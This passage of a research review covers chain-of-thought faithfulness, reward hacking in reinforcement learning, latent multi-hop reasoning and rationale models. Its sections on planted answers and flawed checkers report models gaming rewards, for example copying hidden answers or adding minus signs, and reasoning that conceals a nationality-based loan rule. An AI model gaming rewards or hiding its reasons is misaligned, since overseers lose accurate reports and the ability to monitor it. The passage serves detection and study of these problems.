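The measure rises with $k$ even if mentions are rare and random, though Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign of incompleteness. A model that mentions the hint in 13% of its attempts has a probability of $1-0.87^{16}$, or 0.89, of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Someone who read only one of those attempts would usually find no mention of it. Zaman and Srivastava also argue that random mentions would produce similar growth for every cue, but the curve for the metadata cue will look almost flat if mentions of it are much rarer.

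Their experiment on how the hint reaches the answer is more convincing. Let $p(x,c)$ be the probability of the suggested answer when the model has the question $x$ and the reasoning $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question with the hint and the reasoning that the model wrote for it. The hint's effect has a direct part and an indirect part, each averaged over questions:

$$\text{direct}=p(x_h,c)-p(x,c), \qquad \text{indirect}=p(x,c_h)-p(x,c).$$

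The direct effect is measured by adding the hint while keeping the original reasoning. The indirect effect is measured by leaving the hint out but giving the model the reasoning it wrote with the hint. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three models on all three question sets, although the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares.

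So the written reasoning often carried some of the hint's influence. In the museum example, the claim in the chain of thought that Lind founded the Vessel Museum could lead the model to answer "Marta Lind" even after the experimenter removed the curator's remark. But a reader would not learn from the reasoning that the remark was the reason for the claim.

Zaman and Srivastava claim only that a model's failure to mention a hint doesn't prove its reasoning unfaithful, and their results support that. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but consider any notable amount of it dangerous.

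Two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and the reasoning model Qwen3 32B, also usually left the cue out, though the omission rate fell to 65% in the best case. With Qwen3 32B, extra attempts produced more mentions of all three cues. The exact rates are uncertain because they rely on another language model to detect mentions of the cue in each chain of thought. Only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The other faithfulness results still held when Zaman and Srivastava kept only chains that contained none of the hint's words.

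### Contradictory answers without a hint

People rarely put the answer in the question, so hint tests provide little evidence of how often ordinary reasoning is unfaithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. They gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether one place is south of another and the same question with the places swapped. In each pair, the correct answer is yes to one question and no to the other.

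One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrote that the comparison wasn't meaningful for places on different continents, and again answered no. It gave this wrong answer in 126 of 200 attempts.

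Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to favour yes or no by at least 5 percentage points on that type of question, and its errors on the pair had to go in the favoured direction. The rates for some of the models were:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
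|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

Earlier versions of the study gave rates between 3.2% and 19.6%. They fell after the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks far more faithful here than in Chen and colleagues' hint test, but the two figures have different denominators. The 0.04% is a share of all pairs, and in most of them the model showed no sign of a bias that its reasoning could have left out. A hint test counts only answers that a known cue has changed. A model that is rarely biased could therefore have a low figure here even if it seldom mentions the biases it does have.

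Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the models lean towards yes or no first and then find reasons, but they say they haven't established this. Swapping the names might also lead a model to recall different facts. Across the eight models with the most data, a median of 52% of the unfaithful pairs used different facts but the same type of argument, so different recall could explain those. A median of 18% used the same facts but a different argument, which different recall can't explain.

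They also examined correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition. One problem asks for which positive integers $n$ the equation $2a^n+3b^n=4c^n$ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of numbers for $n=2$, which failed, and then claimed that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every $n\geq 2$. Its final answer, $n=1$, is right, but its reasoning contains no such examination. When the researchers showed it this step in a separate conversation, it classified the step as an obviously invalid deduction.

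Reasoning models made such unsupported leaps less often than ordinary models from the same companies. But the response about $n=1$ would get full marks if only its final answer were checked.

### How a reward for right answers teaches a shortcut

An outcome reward, like the loss on labelled answers, treats every route to a right answer alike. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes several responses to the same question and each gets a reward $r_i$. Training compares each reward with the others in the group:

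$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Training makes every token of the response more probable if $A_i$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose that two of five responses pass the check and get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The two that passed then have $A_i=1.22$, and the rest have $-0.82$. Training reinforces the two passing responses equally, even if one solved the problem and the other copied the answer from the prompt after a page of irrelevant algebra.

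Copying can then replace genuine attempts because it earns the reward more often. Suppose the model tries to solve the problem in 95% of its responses and succeeds in 30% of those attempts. In the other 5%, it copies the answer and always passes. The average reward is $0.95\times0.3+0.05\times1=0.335$. Copying earns 0.665 more than the average, while trying to solve the problem earns 0.035 less. Training therefore makes genuine attempts rarer, and their reward falls further below the average as copying raises it.

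Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in a reward without doing the intended task. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes coding agents, such as Claude Sonnet 4, that looked ahead at later versions of a program, which contained the solution. Anyone who read the agents' reasoning closely could see this. Wang and colleagues wanted to detect hacks that the reasoning doesn't reveal, so they trained models that used such hacks.

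Researchers placed the correct answer to each mathematics problem in the prompt, disguised as the problem's identification number. One model learned to copy it, and failed when the number was missing or wrong. The researchers then replaced the number with a small calculation, such as 3×3+3 for 12. Models took longer to learn this shortcut but still earned nearly full reward. In another version, the prompt didn't contain the answer, but the checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. Some models worked through the problem as usual, then put a minus sign in front of the result.

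Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a similar design with GRPO in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*. In one setting, the answer appeared as the question's index number. In another, the checker accepted any multiple of 5 as well as the right answer. A third setting involved no extra training, and the prompt included a Stanford professor's opinion. For questions about code, they either put the answer at the start of the prompt without comment or used a checker that accepted any answer containing a 2.

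In one problem, the task is to find the constant term of $(1+x^2)(1-1/x)^6$, which is 16. The model trained with the multiples-of-5 checker correctly found the two contributions, 1 and 15, and wrote that adding them would give the constant term, but then answered 15. The checker accepted this, and the mistake is easy to miss because nearly all the working is right.

### Detecting shortcuts from early confidence

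Copying a number takes less work than solving a problem, so a model that copies should have its answer earlier. Wang and colleagues used this idea in a method called TRACE. They cut the chain of thought at various points, make the model answer at once, and average the reward over several sampled answers. If $R(t)$ is the average reward after a fraction $t$ of the chain, the score is the area under the curve:

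$$\int_0^1 R(t)\,dt.$$

A model that needs its whole chain to find the answer scores near 0, and one that can answer from the start scores near 1. The method resembles the truncation test of Lanham and colleagues, but measures whether the early answer would earn the reward rather than whether it matches the final answer. Wang and colleagues flag a response if it scores higher than the model's average before training.

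On mathematics problems with the hidden identification number, TRACE detected almost all the hacks by a 3-billion-parameter model, with few false alarms. A much larger language model that read the reasoning did clearly worse. TRACE also helped to find the flaw in the data. When only about a quarter of the training problems contained the hidden answer, the researchers sorted responses into two groups by score and asked a language model how the groups differed. It identified the problem numbers as the source.

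TRACE needs a checker, and it has to sample several answers at every cut. The method of Zhang and colleagues, ConfLens, measures the model's confidence after each step of the reasoning and takes the area under that curve. To estimate confidence, they insert a marker that opens the final answer and look at the probabilities $p_i$ of the possible next tokens:

$$C=\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

$C$ is the negative of the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so a value nearer zero means the model is closer to having settled on an answer. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, $C$ is −0.69, and if one has 0.98 and the other 0.02, $C$ is −0.10. Calculating $C$ doesn't require the correct answer or extra samples.

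To identify shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues removed the cue and asked the question again. If the model was right with the cue but wrong without it, they labelled the original response a shortcut. For the flawed checkers, they marked the same answer again with a correct checker.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5 3B with five ways of measuring confidence. The figures are AUROC scores, the probability that a random shortcut response gets a higher score than a random faithful one, so 0.5 is chance:

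| Measure of confidence | Maths, professor's hint | Maths, hidden answer | Maths, flawed checker | Code, professor's hint | Code, answer in prompt | Code, flawed checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.748 | 0.947 | 0.100 | 0.630 | 0.749 | 0.307 |
| Agreement among eight sampled answers | 0.702 | 0.923 | 0.941 | 0.623 | 0.716 | 0.743 |
| Model's own pass-or-fail prediction | 0.283 | 0.437 | 0.467 | 0.135 | 0.261 | 0.572 |
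| Model's own score from 0 to 100 | 0.763 | 0.406 | 0.475 | 0.330 | 0.588 | 0.540 |
| Negative entropy | 0.784 | 0.874 | 0.904 | 0.637 | 0.774 | 0.773 |

Shortcut responses generally came with earlier confidence, at least on measures that didn't rely on the model's own report. Negative entropy, the researchers' own measure, was best in four of the six settings. Agreement among samples did better in the other two, as did the probability of the correct answer when the prompt contained a hidden answer. The probability measure failed with the flawed checkers because training with them had led the model to settle on wrong answers.

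Zhang and colleagues also compared ConfLens with TRACE on three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters each. For all three, ConfLens had the higher AUROC on code and on mathematics with the professor's hint, while TRACE had the higher AUROC on mathematics with the hidden answer. The main practical difference was speed. ConfLens took less than half a second per question, and TRACE took about four seconds. GPT-4o, which was given only the written reasoning, did worse than both in nearly every setting.

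The shortcut labels are open to question. In one example, 93 students take mathematics, a language or both, and the model must find how many take only mathematics. When the answer was hidden in the prompt, the model correctly derived 39. Without it, the model derived 39 again, then changed its answer to 28 because that would fit the options "typically provided" with such problems. Zhang and colleagues label this a shortcut, even though the first derivation was sound. The model had trained on prompts that always contained the answer, so removing it may have caused the failure. Wang and colleagues instead supply a wrong answer and check whether the model fails. Failure in that test is better evidence of copying.

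A model can also be confident early without taking a shortcut. DeepSeek-R1 had its answer from the start on many of the MMLU questions Boppana and colleagues tested, because they were easy for it. In the experiments with planted answers, the shortcut cases were problems the model got wrong without help, so early confidence suggested a shortcut. It would be weaker evidence in a set that mixed easy and hard questions.

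Wang and colleagues recognise a related problem. A model may learn to keep writing after it has settled its answer, which would raise its TRACE scores even on clean questions. They suggest measuring the increase on questions known to have no flaw and adjusting the threshold. They tested models with up to 14 billion parameters and found hacks harder to detect in the more capable ones.

### Reasoning left over from training

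Reinforcement learning strengthens all the text before a rewarded answer, including sentences that contributed nothing to it. A model may also need some written steps early in training and later learn to get the answer straight from the prompt. An outcome reward does not discourage the unneeded steps unless longer responses are more likely to fail. On this account, some reasoning is left over from earlier in training, and it can misdescribe how the model reached its answer even if nothing in training rewarded concealment.

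In a preliminary experiment, *Do models say what they learn?*, researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B to assess invented loan applications and rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning before the recommendation, but the reward for a correct recommendation did not depend on the content of that reasoning. After about 150 training steps, the model followed the rule almost perfectly. It mentioned nationality in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, but never gave it as a reason for its recommendation.

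The researchers also tried rules based on other attributes, such as age, occupation and income. Responses that used the attribute as a reason usually became more common with training if they had tended to be right beforehand, and rarer if they had tended to be wrong. The changes were small, but they are what one would expect if training preserves whatever text happens to accompany a reward.

The reasoning still influenced the recommendations, however. The researchers took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, changed the applicant's nationality in the prompt, and kept the reasoning the same. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. If the reasoning had no influence, most of them should have changed to match the new nationality.

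This shows that the model follows the text when the text conflicts with the application of the rule, but not that the model needs the text to apply the rule. The same is true of the misleading chains in Cox and colleagues' experiments.

The reasoning could convey the decision without naming nationality by describing the same finances differently. Two applications differed only in the applicant's nationality, Canadian or American, and both showed expenses $1,090 above income. The model called the shortfall a minor concern for the Canadian but wrote that the American's risk of default was relatively high. Either assessment could pass as ordinary leniency or caution on its own, so the bias is visible only when the two are compared.

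## Whether language models take the middle step internally

The loan-assessment model applied a rule about nationality that it never gave as a reason, so a step that is missing from the text may still have taken place in the activations. Researchers can look for such a step when a question has a definite intermediate answer. One example is "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" The answer is the United States, because Johansson was born in 1984 and Los Angeles hosted the Games that year. A model that answers immediately may have recalled the year internally and used it to find the host. But Johansson's name also often appears near "United States" in text, so the model may have learned to associate the two without using the year.

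Unlike the questions in HotpotQA and MuSiQue, this one comes without a passage. The model must have learned both facts in training, and the bridge entity, 1984, doesn't appear in the prompt. There is also no written reasoning to edit. Researchers therefore examine the activations, choose questions that the model can't answer by direct association, or train a model on new facts so that they know exactly what text it learned them from.

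### Looking for each hop separately

A language model passes its input through a fixed series of layers, and the last layer's activations for the final token determine what the model writes next. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked for the two steps in the layers of three sizes of LLaMA-2 (2023). One of their 45,595 prompts is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

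For the first hop, they took the activation $x^l$ that layer $l$ produces at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and read it as if it came from the last layer. Let $W_U$ be the matrix that turns the last layer's numbers into a score for each possible token, and let $b$ be the first token of the bridge entity's name. The model's recall of the bridge entity at that layer is

$$\text{recall}^l = \log \operatorname{softmax}\big(\text{LayerNorm}(x^l)\,W_U\big)_b .$$

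They compared this with the recall of Stevie Wonder when the prompt named the song "Thriller" instead. In the largest model, at the best layer, recall was higher with "Superstition" for 78% of prompts, compared with 50% expected by chance. A song title could increase recall of its singer regardless of the rest of the phrase, so they also kept the title and changed the relation, for instance to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". Recall was higher with the original wording for 76% of prompts.

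To test the second hop, the researchers shifted the activation in the direction that increased recall of the bridge entity and checked whether the model's prediction moved closer to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The prediction moved closer for at most 61% of prompts in the largest model and 64% in the smallest. Larger models therefore showed more evidence of the first hop but not of the second.

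Yang and colleagues counted both hops as present when a prompt passed both tests. The smallest model passed both on up to 46% of prompts when they changed the song, and up to 38% when they changed the relation. They compare these figures with 25%, the rate expected if passing each test were a coin flip. But the model passed the first test on up to 71% of prompts and the second on up to 64%. At those rates, it would pass both about 45% of the time even if the tests were unrelated. The combined figure therefore adds little evidence that the model used the first step to take the second.

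The results varied widely between kinds of question. For 12 of the 52 kinds, the largest model passed both tests on more than 64% of prompts. Questions about the president of the country with a certain anthem gave strong evidence for the second hop in all three model sizes.

### A bridge entity found too late

The order of the layers may explain why the second hop is weaker. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They removed questions a model could answer from only part of the prompt, such as "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared the questions each model got right with questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

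To find out what an activation contained, the researchers copied it into a different prompt, a list of names with short descriptions that began "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East". If the model continued the list with John Lennon, the activation contained the bridge entity.

Across six models, the bridge entity appeared in 41% to 78% of cases at the end of the phrase that describes it, mostly in early layers. The final answer appeared in later layers, at the end of the prompt. In LLaMA 3 8B (2024), which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. When the model answered correctly, the answer first appeared at layer 13.5 on average.

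A delay matters because the prompt goes through the layers only once. If the model stores the fact about Lennon's wife in layer 10 but doesn't identify Lennon until layer 12, it can't go back to look her up. Biran and colleagues tested this idea with a method they call back-patching:

1. Run the prompt and record the activation of one token at a later layer.
2. Run the same prompt again and insert the recorded activation at an earlier layer, in the same position.
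3. Let the model continue from there to an answer.

Back-patching lets the model use its earlier layers again. It corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the token.

These rates are upper bounds, because a question counts as corrected if any pair of layers leads to the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, and some may succeed by luck. Biran and colleagues don't offer back-patching as a practical method, since nobody knows in advance which layers to choose, and they expect chain of thought to work far better.

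Two of the six models, LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, showed the opposite pattern, with the bridge entity appearing slightly earlier on average in failures than in successes. Models can also fail because the bridge entity is too prominent. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes a 2025 study in which later layers gave the bridge entity so much weight that it ranked above the correct answer. In the example above, a model making this error would answer "John Lennon".

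*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether models go through the hops in layer order, and looks for other mechanisms that could explain the earlier observations. Even if the order is less tidy than Biran and colleagues suggest, the number of layers limits how many dependent steps a model can take before it writes something. Pan and colleagues cite proofs and experiments as evidence for this limit.

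### Questions whose two ends never appear together

Finding a bridge entity in the activations doesn't prove that the model used it to reach the answer. The other approach is to ask only questions that the model is unlikely to answer by direct association. Biran and colleagues' shortened prompts detect some of these associations, but a model may link Yoko Ono with "Imagine" only when given the full wording.

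Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, searched training text instead. Their rules would exclude the Johansson question, which they use as an example of what can go wrong. The United States is also the country where Johansson was born, and a model could reach the right answer through that fact.

Yang and colleagues built about 100,000 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Most companies don't publish their training text, so the researchers used 4.8 billion documents from six public collections as a substitute. They discarded every question whose starting name and answer appeared in the same document, which left 7,232. They also asked each model the questions again with "the person" in place of the name, and discarded the correct answers that the model could have guessed.

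They then told the models to answer directly. Their measure, latent composability, is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets right among those for which it knows both single facts. The two best of 41 models scored as follows:

| Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | GPT-4o (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Bridge entity is a country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Bridge entity is a year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

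The overall scores mostly reflect the questions about years, which make up 6,975 of the 7,232. Only 166 questions have a country as the bridge entity, for example one asking for the national anthem of the country where a certain university is located. The same models could have scored 10% or 70% overall with a different mix of questions.

Yang and colleagues suggest that training text more often presents facts about countries together. In Mistral 7B, they also found the bridge entity in the activations more often when it was a country than when it was a year. The high score on country questions therefore seems to come at least partly from taking the middle step.

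When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it got 92.8% of the questions right, and the kind of bridge entity made much less difference. So the model could combine the facts, but for most questions it had to write down the year first.

To measure the effect of their precautions, Yang and colleagues made a second, unfiltered dataset with nearly the same mixture of questions. The models scored about three times as high on it. Direct associations probably explain much of the difference, though the filtering may also have removed the best-known people and places, whose facts could be easier to combine. The problem also affects an earlier set of questions about celebrities, in which the starting name and the answer appeared together in public training text for 85% of questions.

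The substitute documents can't rule out that the two ends appeared together elsewhere in a model's training text. For the small model OLMo 7B (2024), Yang and colleagues had the complete training text in order. They found 110 questions for which OLMo had learned both facts at some point in training and a correct answer was unlikely to be a guess. OLMo answered 13 of these correctly at some point, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the single facts first. The two ends had never appeared together in the text OLMo had been trained on. This is good evidence that a model can learn to combine facts internally from ordinary training, but OLMo rarely did so.

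### Teaching a model new facts

Invented facts give researchers still more control. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024, revised 2025) examines whether models need to write out their reasoning. If they do, people who monitor the text are more likely to notice a harmful plan.

They invented 693 sets of facts. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models on all the single facts, in 30 different wordings. For 450 of the sets, the training data also contained two-hop questions with answers, to teach the models to combine facts. The test used the other 243 sets, with questions such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

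All four models, including GPT-4o, recalled the single facts and usually answered the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. Without writing out the steps, they did no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues could measure the loss in two of the models, and in both it was about the same on the right answers as on answers taken from other questions.

The order in which the layers store the two facts could explain part of this failure, but not all of it. If models stored facts at random depths, the first fact would be in an earlier layer than the second in about half the pairs, and accuracy should be near 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced this order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, but the model still couldn't combine them.

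In another experiment, the loss included an extra term that rewarded the model for having the bridge entity in its activations at layer 10. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, and its two-hop answers didn't improve. The extra term didn't reward the model for using the bridge entity, such as Hay, to find the answer, such as Showing.

The models did better when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. The same-document result may come from a shortcut, since a document that mentions Russ, Hay and Showing in that order can teach a model to go directly from Russ to Showing. When both facts are in the prompt, the model doesn't have to recall either.

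The clearest success came when a model had to combine an invented fact with a real one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked it who created her favourite language or when it was released. Across 17 sets of facts, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It correctly answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions, well above chance, without writing out the intermediate step.

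Balesni and colleagues say that shortcuts can't explain this result. That is convincing for the programming languages, because no text could have linked an invented person to the creator of Scala. It is slightly less convincing for some of the other facts. In one example, Hassan-Virtanen's country of birth is Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname.

Balesni and colleagues attribute the failures to the bridge entity's different role in each fact. Learning that Russ is married to Hay trains the model to produce "Hay" as output, while learning that Hay was born in Showing trains it to respond to "Hay" as input. The internal pattern that leads a model to write a name may not work as a cue for recalling facts about that name. Writing the name down solves the problem because the output then becomes input. The explanation doesn't cover why models can combine an invented fact with a real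 one, and they leave that question open.

### Memorising first and combining later

Researchers can watch the middle step develop by training a small model from scratch. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) did this in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, using an eight-layer model and an artificial world of 2,000 entities, each with 20 randomly chosen facts. They call these facts atomic. An inferred fact combines two atomic facts. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" give "Barack's wife was born in 1964".

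The model trained on the atomic facts and some of the inferred ones. After about 14,000 training steps, it got more than 99% of the training data right, but at most 9.2% of the inferred facts it hadn't seen. Most researchers would stop training there. When training continued for around 50 times as long, the model got almost all the unseen inferred facts right too. This late change from memorising to generalising is called grokking.

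Wang and colleagues looked inside the model and found that, by the end of training, its lower layers found the bridge entity and its upper layers used it to find the answer. Before grokking, the bridge entity was already present at layer 5 but had little influence on the answer. The model had most likely memorised each inferred fact as a whole. So when the methods used on larger models find a bridge entity in the activations, it may still contribute almost nothing to the answer.

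They explain the change by the number of facts that each method has to store. Suppose that the training data contains $N$ atomic facts and $\phi$ times as many inferred ones. A model that memorises everything stores

$$N_{\text{mem}} = (1+\phi)N$$

facts. A model that combines facts needs one copy of the atomic facts in its lower layers and at most one more in its upper layers, so that

$$N_{\text{gen}} \leq 2N.$$

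In the run described above, $\phi$ was 7.2 and $N$ was about 38,000, so the model would have to store roughly 312,000 facts if it memorised them all, or at most 76,000 if it answered by combining them. Both methods fit the training data, but training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, which favours the method that stores fewer facts. Stronger weight decay made the change happen sooner, as this explanation predicts.

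The ratio $\phi$ also affected how quickly the model generalized. At a ratio of 18, it answered 96.7% of the unseen inferred facts correctly before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities without changing the ratio made no such difference. Here, a shortcut and the intended inference can have the same loss on the training answers, but another pressure in training can still favor one over the other.

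*Grokking in the Wild* (2025) puts the threshold at a ratio of around 3.6 for slow generalisation and up to 18 for fast generalisation in small models, and stresses that these values are approximate. According to Pan and colleagues, this study found that natural text often contains too few inferred facts, and that adding artificial ones can raise the ratio enough. They also report that the data needed grows exponentially with the number of hops, although introducing the hops gradually reduces this requirement.

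Wang and colleagues left 5% of the atomic facts out of every inferred fact in training, so their model saw those facts only on their own. It never learned to combine them, even after grokking and two million training steps. The model hadn't stored facts that had never served as a second step in its upper layers, where it needed them.

This may help explain the results with invented spouses. The fact that Hay was born in Showing had also never served as a second step, whereas facts about Scala may often have done so in Llama's training text. The ratio of inferred to atomic facts was also low, at just one to two even in the sets with two-hop training questions. But storage can't be the whole explanation, since Llama still failed after Balesni and colleagues trained the second facts into later layers.

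### Arithmetic that depends on the order of the premises

A model can also learn the middle steps in a form that works only for one arrangement of the problem. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025), Lin and colleagues trained models to solve chains of simple equations without writing anything down. An invented example in the same style is:

> a = 5. b = a + 3. c = b − 2. What is c?

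When the equations always came in the same order, the models worked through them step by step in their activations and scored well. Models trained on equations in shuffled order didn't learn to do this, probably because these models read from left to right. If $c = b - 2$ comes first, the model can't calculate $c$ yet and has to return to the equation after finding $b$.

The models trained on shuffled equations made more mistakes when several equations subtracted a variable, as in "c = 10 − b". In the example above, a model can ignore the order, add up the numbers with their signs, and get the right answer, 5 + 3 − 2 = 6. If the last equation is "c = 10 − b", the same method gives 5 + 3 + 10 = 18, but the correct answer is 10 − 8 = 2. Pan and colleagues compare the shortcut to treating the problem as a bag of words, in which order doesn't matter.

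Lin and colleagues conclude that models that reason without writing out their steps are using shortcuts and not truly reasoning. That seems too broad, because the models trained on equations in a fixed order did calculate the intermediate values. Their flaw was relying on the position of each equation. The conclusion better fits the models trained on shuffled equations, which added up signed numbers without calculating the intermediate values.

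### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

A model can also take the middle step and use a direct association at the same time, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did in the Dallas test. Lindsey and colleagues traced its answer through features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts.

On the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of the work, the model then combined "Texas" with a feature for "say a capital" to reach "Austin". On the other route, the features for Dallas promoted "Austin" directly.

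Replacing Texas with California changed the answer to Sacramento, which shows that the two-step route affected the answer. If the model had relied only on the direct route, it would still have answered "Austin". The direct route continued to favour Austin, but not strongly enough to determine the answer. The experiment used only one model and doesn't show how the two routes would compare on other questions.

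Yang and colleagues' method of filtering questions by their training text would have excluded this question, because Dallas and Austin appear together in many documents, yet the model took the middle step. Filtering makes correct answers to the remaining questions better evidence of latent reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model skipped the step on the questions removed.

Having two routes can make it harder to correct a model's knowledge. Suppose an edit taught the model that Dallas was in California. The two-step route would then lead to Sacramento, but the direct route would still lead to Austin. Pan and colleagues describe a 2024 study that traced failed edits of this kind to direct links between the first and last items of a chain.

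### Two and three hops in newer models

Balesni and colleagues also tested leading models on Biran and colleagues' questions. Every model did better with written reasoning than without it, though the gap may have been smaller for larger models. Balesni and colleagues caution that the models could have memorised some of the answers.

In January 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported results for longer chains. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) correctly answered 60% of his two-hop questions and 34% of his three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) correctly answered 31% and 7%.

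A two-hop question requires the model to connect facts once, and a three-hop question requires it to do so twice. If each connection succeeded independently and equally often, the three-hop score would be the square of the two-hop score. That would be 36% for Gemini 3 Pro and 10% for Claude Opus 4, fairly close to the actual figures. This is consistent with the models connecting facts one at a time, but the difficulty of the individual facts also affects both scores. Direct associations are less likely to explain the three-hop answers than the two-hop ones, because fewer texts will mention both ends of a longer chain.

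Gemini 3 Pro's 60% isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 7.6% on Yang and colleagues' questions. GPT-4o scored 84.5% when the bridge entity was a country and 5.7% when it was a year, so a different choice of questions could produce a gap that large even if the models hadn't improved. Yang and colleagues also searched OLMo's complete training text to make sure that the two ends of a question never appeared together, which outside researchers can't do for Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.

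## Attempts to make the answer pass through the steps

A model that can connect two facts in its activations may not need the reasoning it writes, and training based only on correct answers does not change that. Repairing a dataset changes which rules give correct answers. Other methods try to control where the answer comes from by hiding the input from the component that produces the answer, training on altered rationales, splitting up the task, or changing the rewards and updates in reinforcement learning.

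### Answering from selected words

In a select-then-predict model, one component selects words from the input and another answers from those words alone. Let $h$ have a 1 for every word of the input $x$ that the selector keeps and a 0 for every word it drops. The answer is then

$$a = \text{predict}(h \odot x), \qquad h = \text{select}(x),$$

where $h \odot x$ is the input with only the kept words left in.

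Usually nobody tells the selector which words to keep. Lei and colleagues, who proposed this design in 2016, trained both components together to predict the right label from a short selection. A word is either in or out, so gradient descent can't adjust the selection smoothly, and they had to use reinforcement learning, which can give unstable results. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoided this by training the parts separately:

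1. Train a model on the full texts and score how important each word is to its predictions.
2. Keep the words with the highest scores, or the unbroken run of words with the highest total.
3. Train a new model on the remaining snippets only.

"Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction" (Jain et al., 2020) reports better predictions than jointly trained models gave. It calls the explanations faithful by construction because the model that made the predictions saw no other text.

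The guarantee that the predictor uses only the selected words doesn't cover the selector, which reads the whole input and can decide the answer before it selects anything. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) gives a minimal example. A selector decides whether a text is positive or negative, then keeps the first word if it is positive and the first two if it is negative. The predictor can then answer by counting the words. Its answer depends entirely on the selection, but the selected words don't explain why the text is positive or negative.

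Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, looked for signs of such codes in trained models. They trained a separate classifier to predict the model's decision from the pattern of ones and zeros alone. For film reviews with two possible labels, it was right 69% of the time for a model of Lei and colleagues' type and 54% for one of Jain and colleagues' type. For news stories with four possible topics, the figures were 41% and 35%. These results are above chance, but Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that they don't prove the predictors used the patterns.

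A selector can also decide the answer without using a code, by basing its choice on one part of the text and passing a different part to the predictor. In the museum passage, it could choose Dahl because his name comes first, then pass on only "Dahl founded the Vessel Museum". The predictor returns the only person named in that sentence, and the sentence looks like a good reason for the answer.

In *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, Holvoet (2025) demonstrated the leak with FEVER, a dataset in which a model decides whether a document supports or refutes a claim. The document is of little use without the claim, and a BERT model trained only on the documents got 53% of the validation set right. Holvoet penalised a selector for keeping any of the claim. The best models then kept none of it but still scored 82%, while a BERT model trained separately on the full texts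 scored only 49% on the same selections. The selector must have encoded the answer in its selections in a form that its own predictor had learned to decode.

The leak also appeared without the penalty. In some ordinary runs, the selector kept only 2% to 4% of the claim, and the model scored 85% or 86%. In other runs, which differed only in their random starting values, the selector kept most of the claim.

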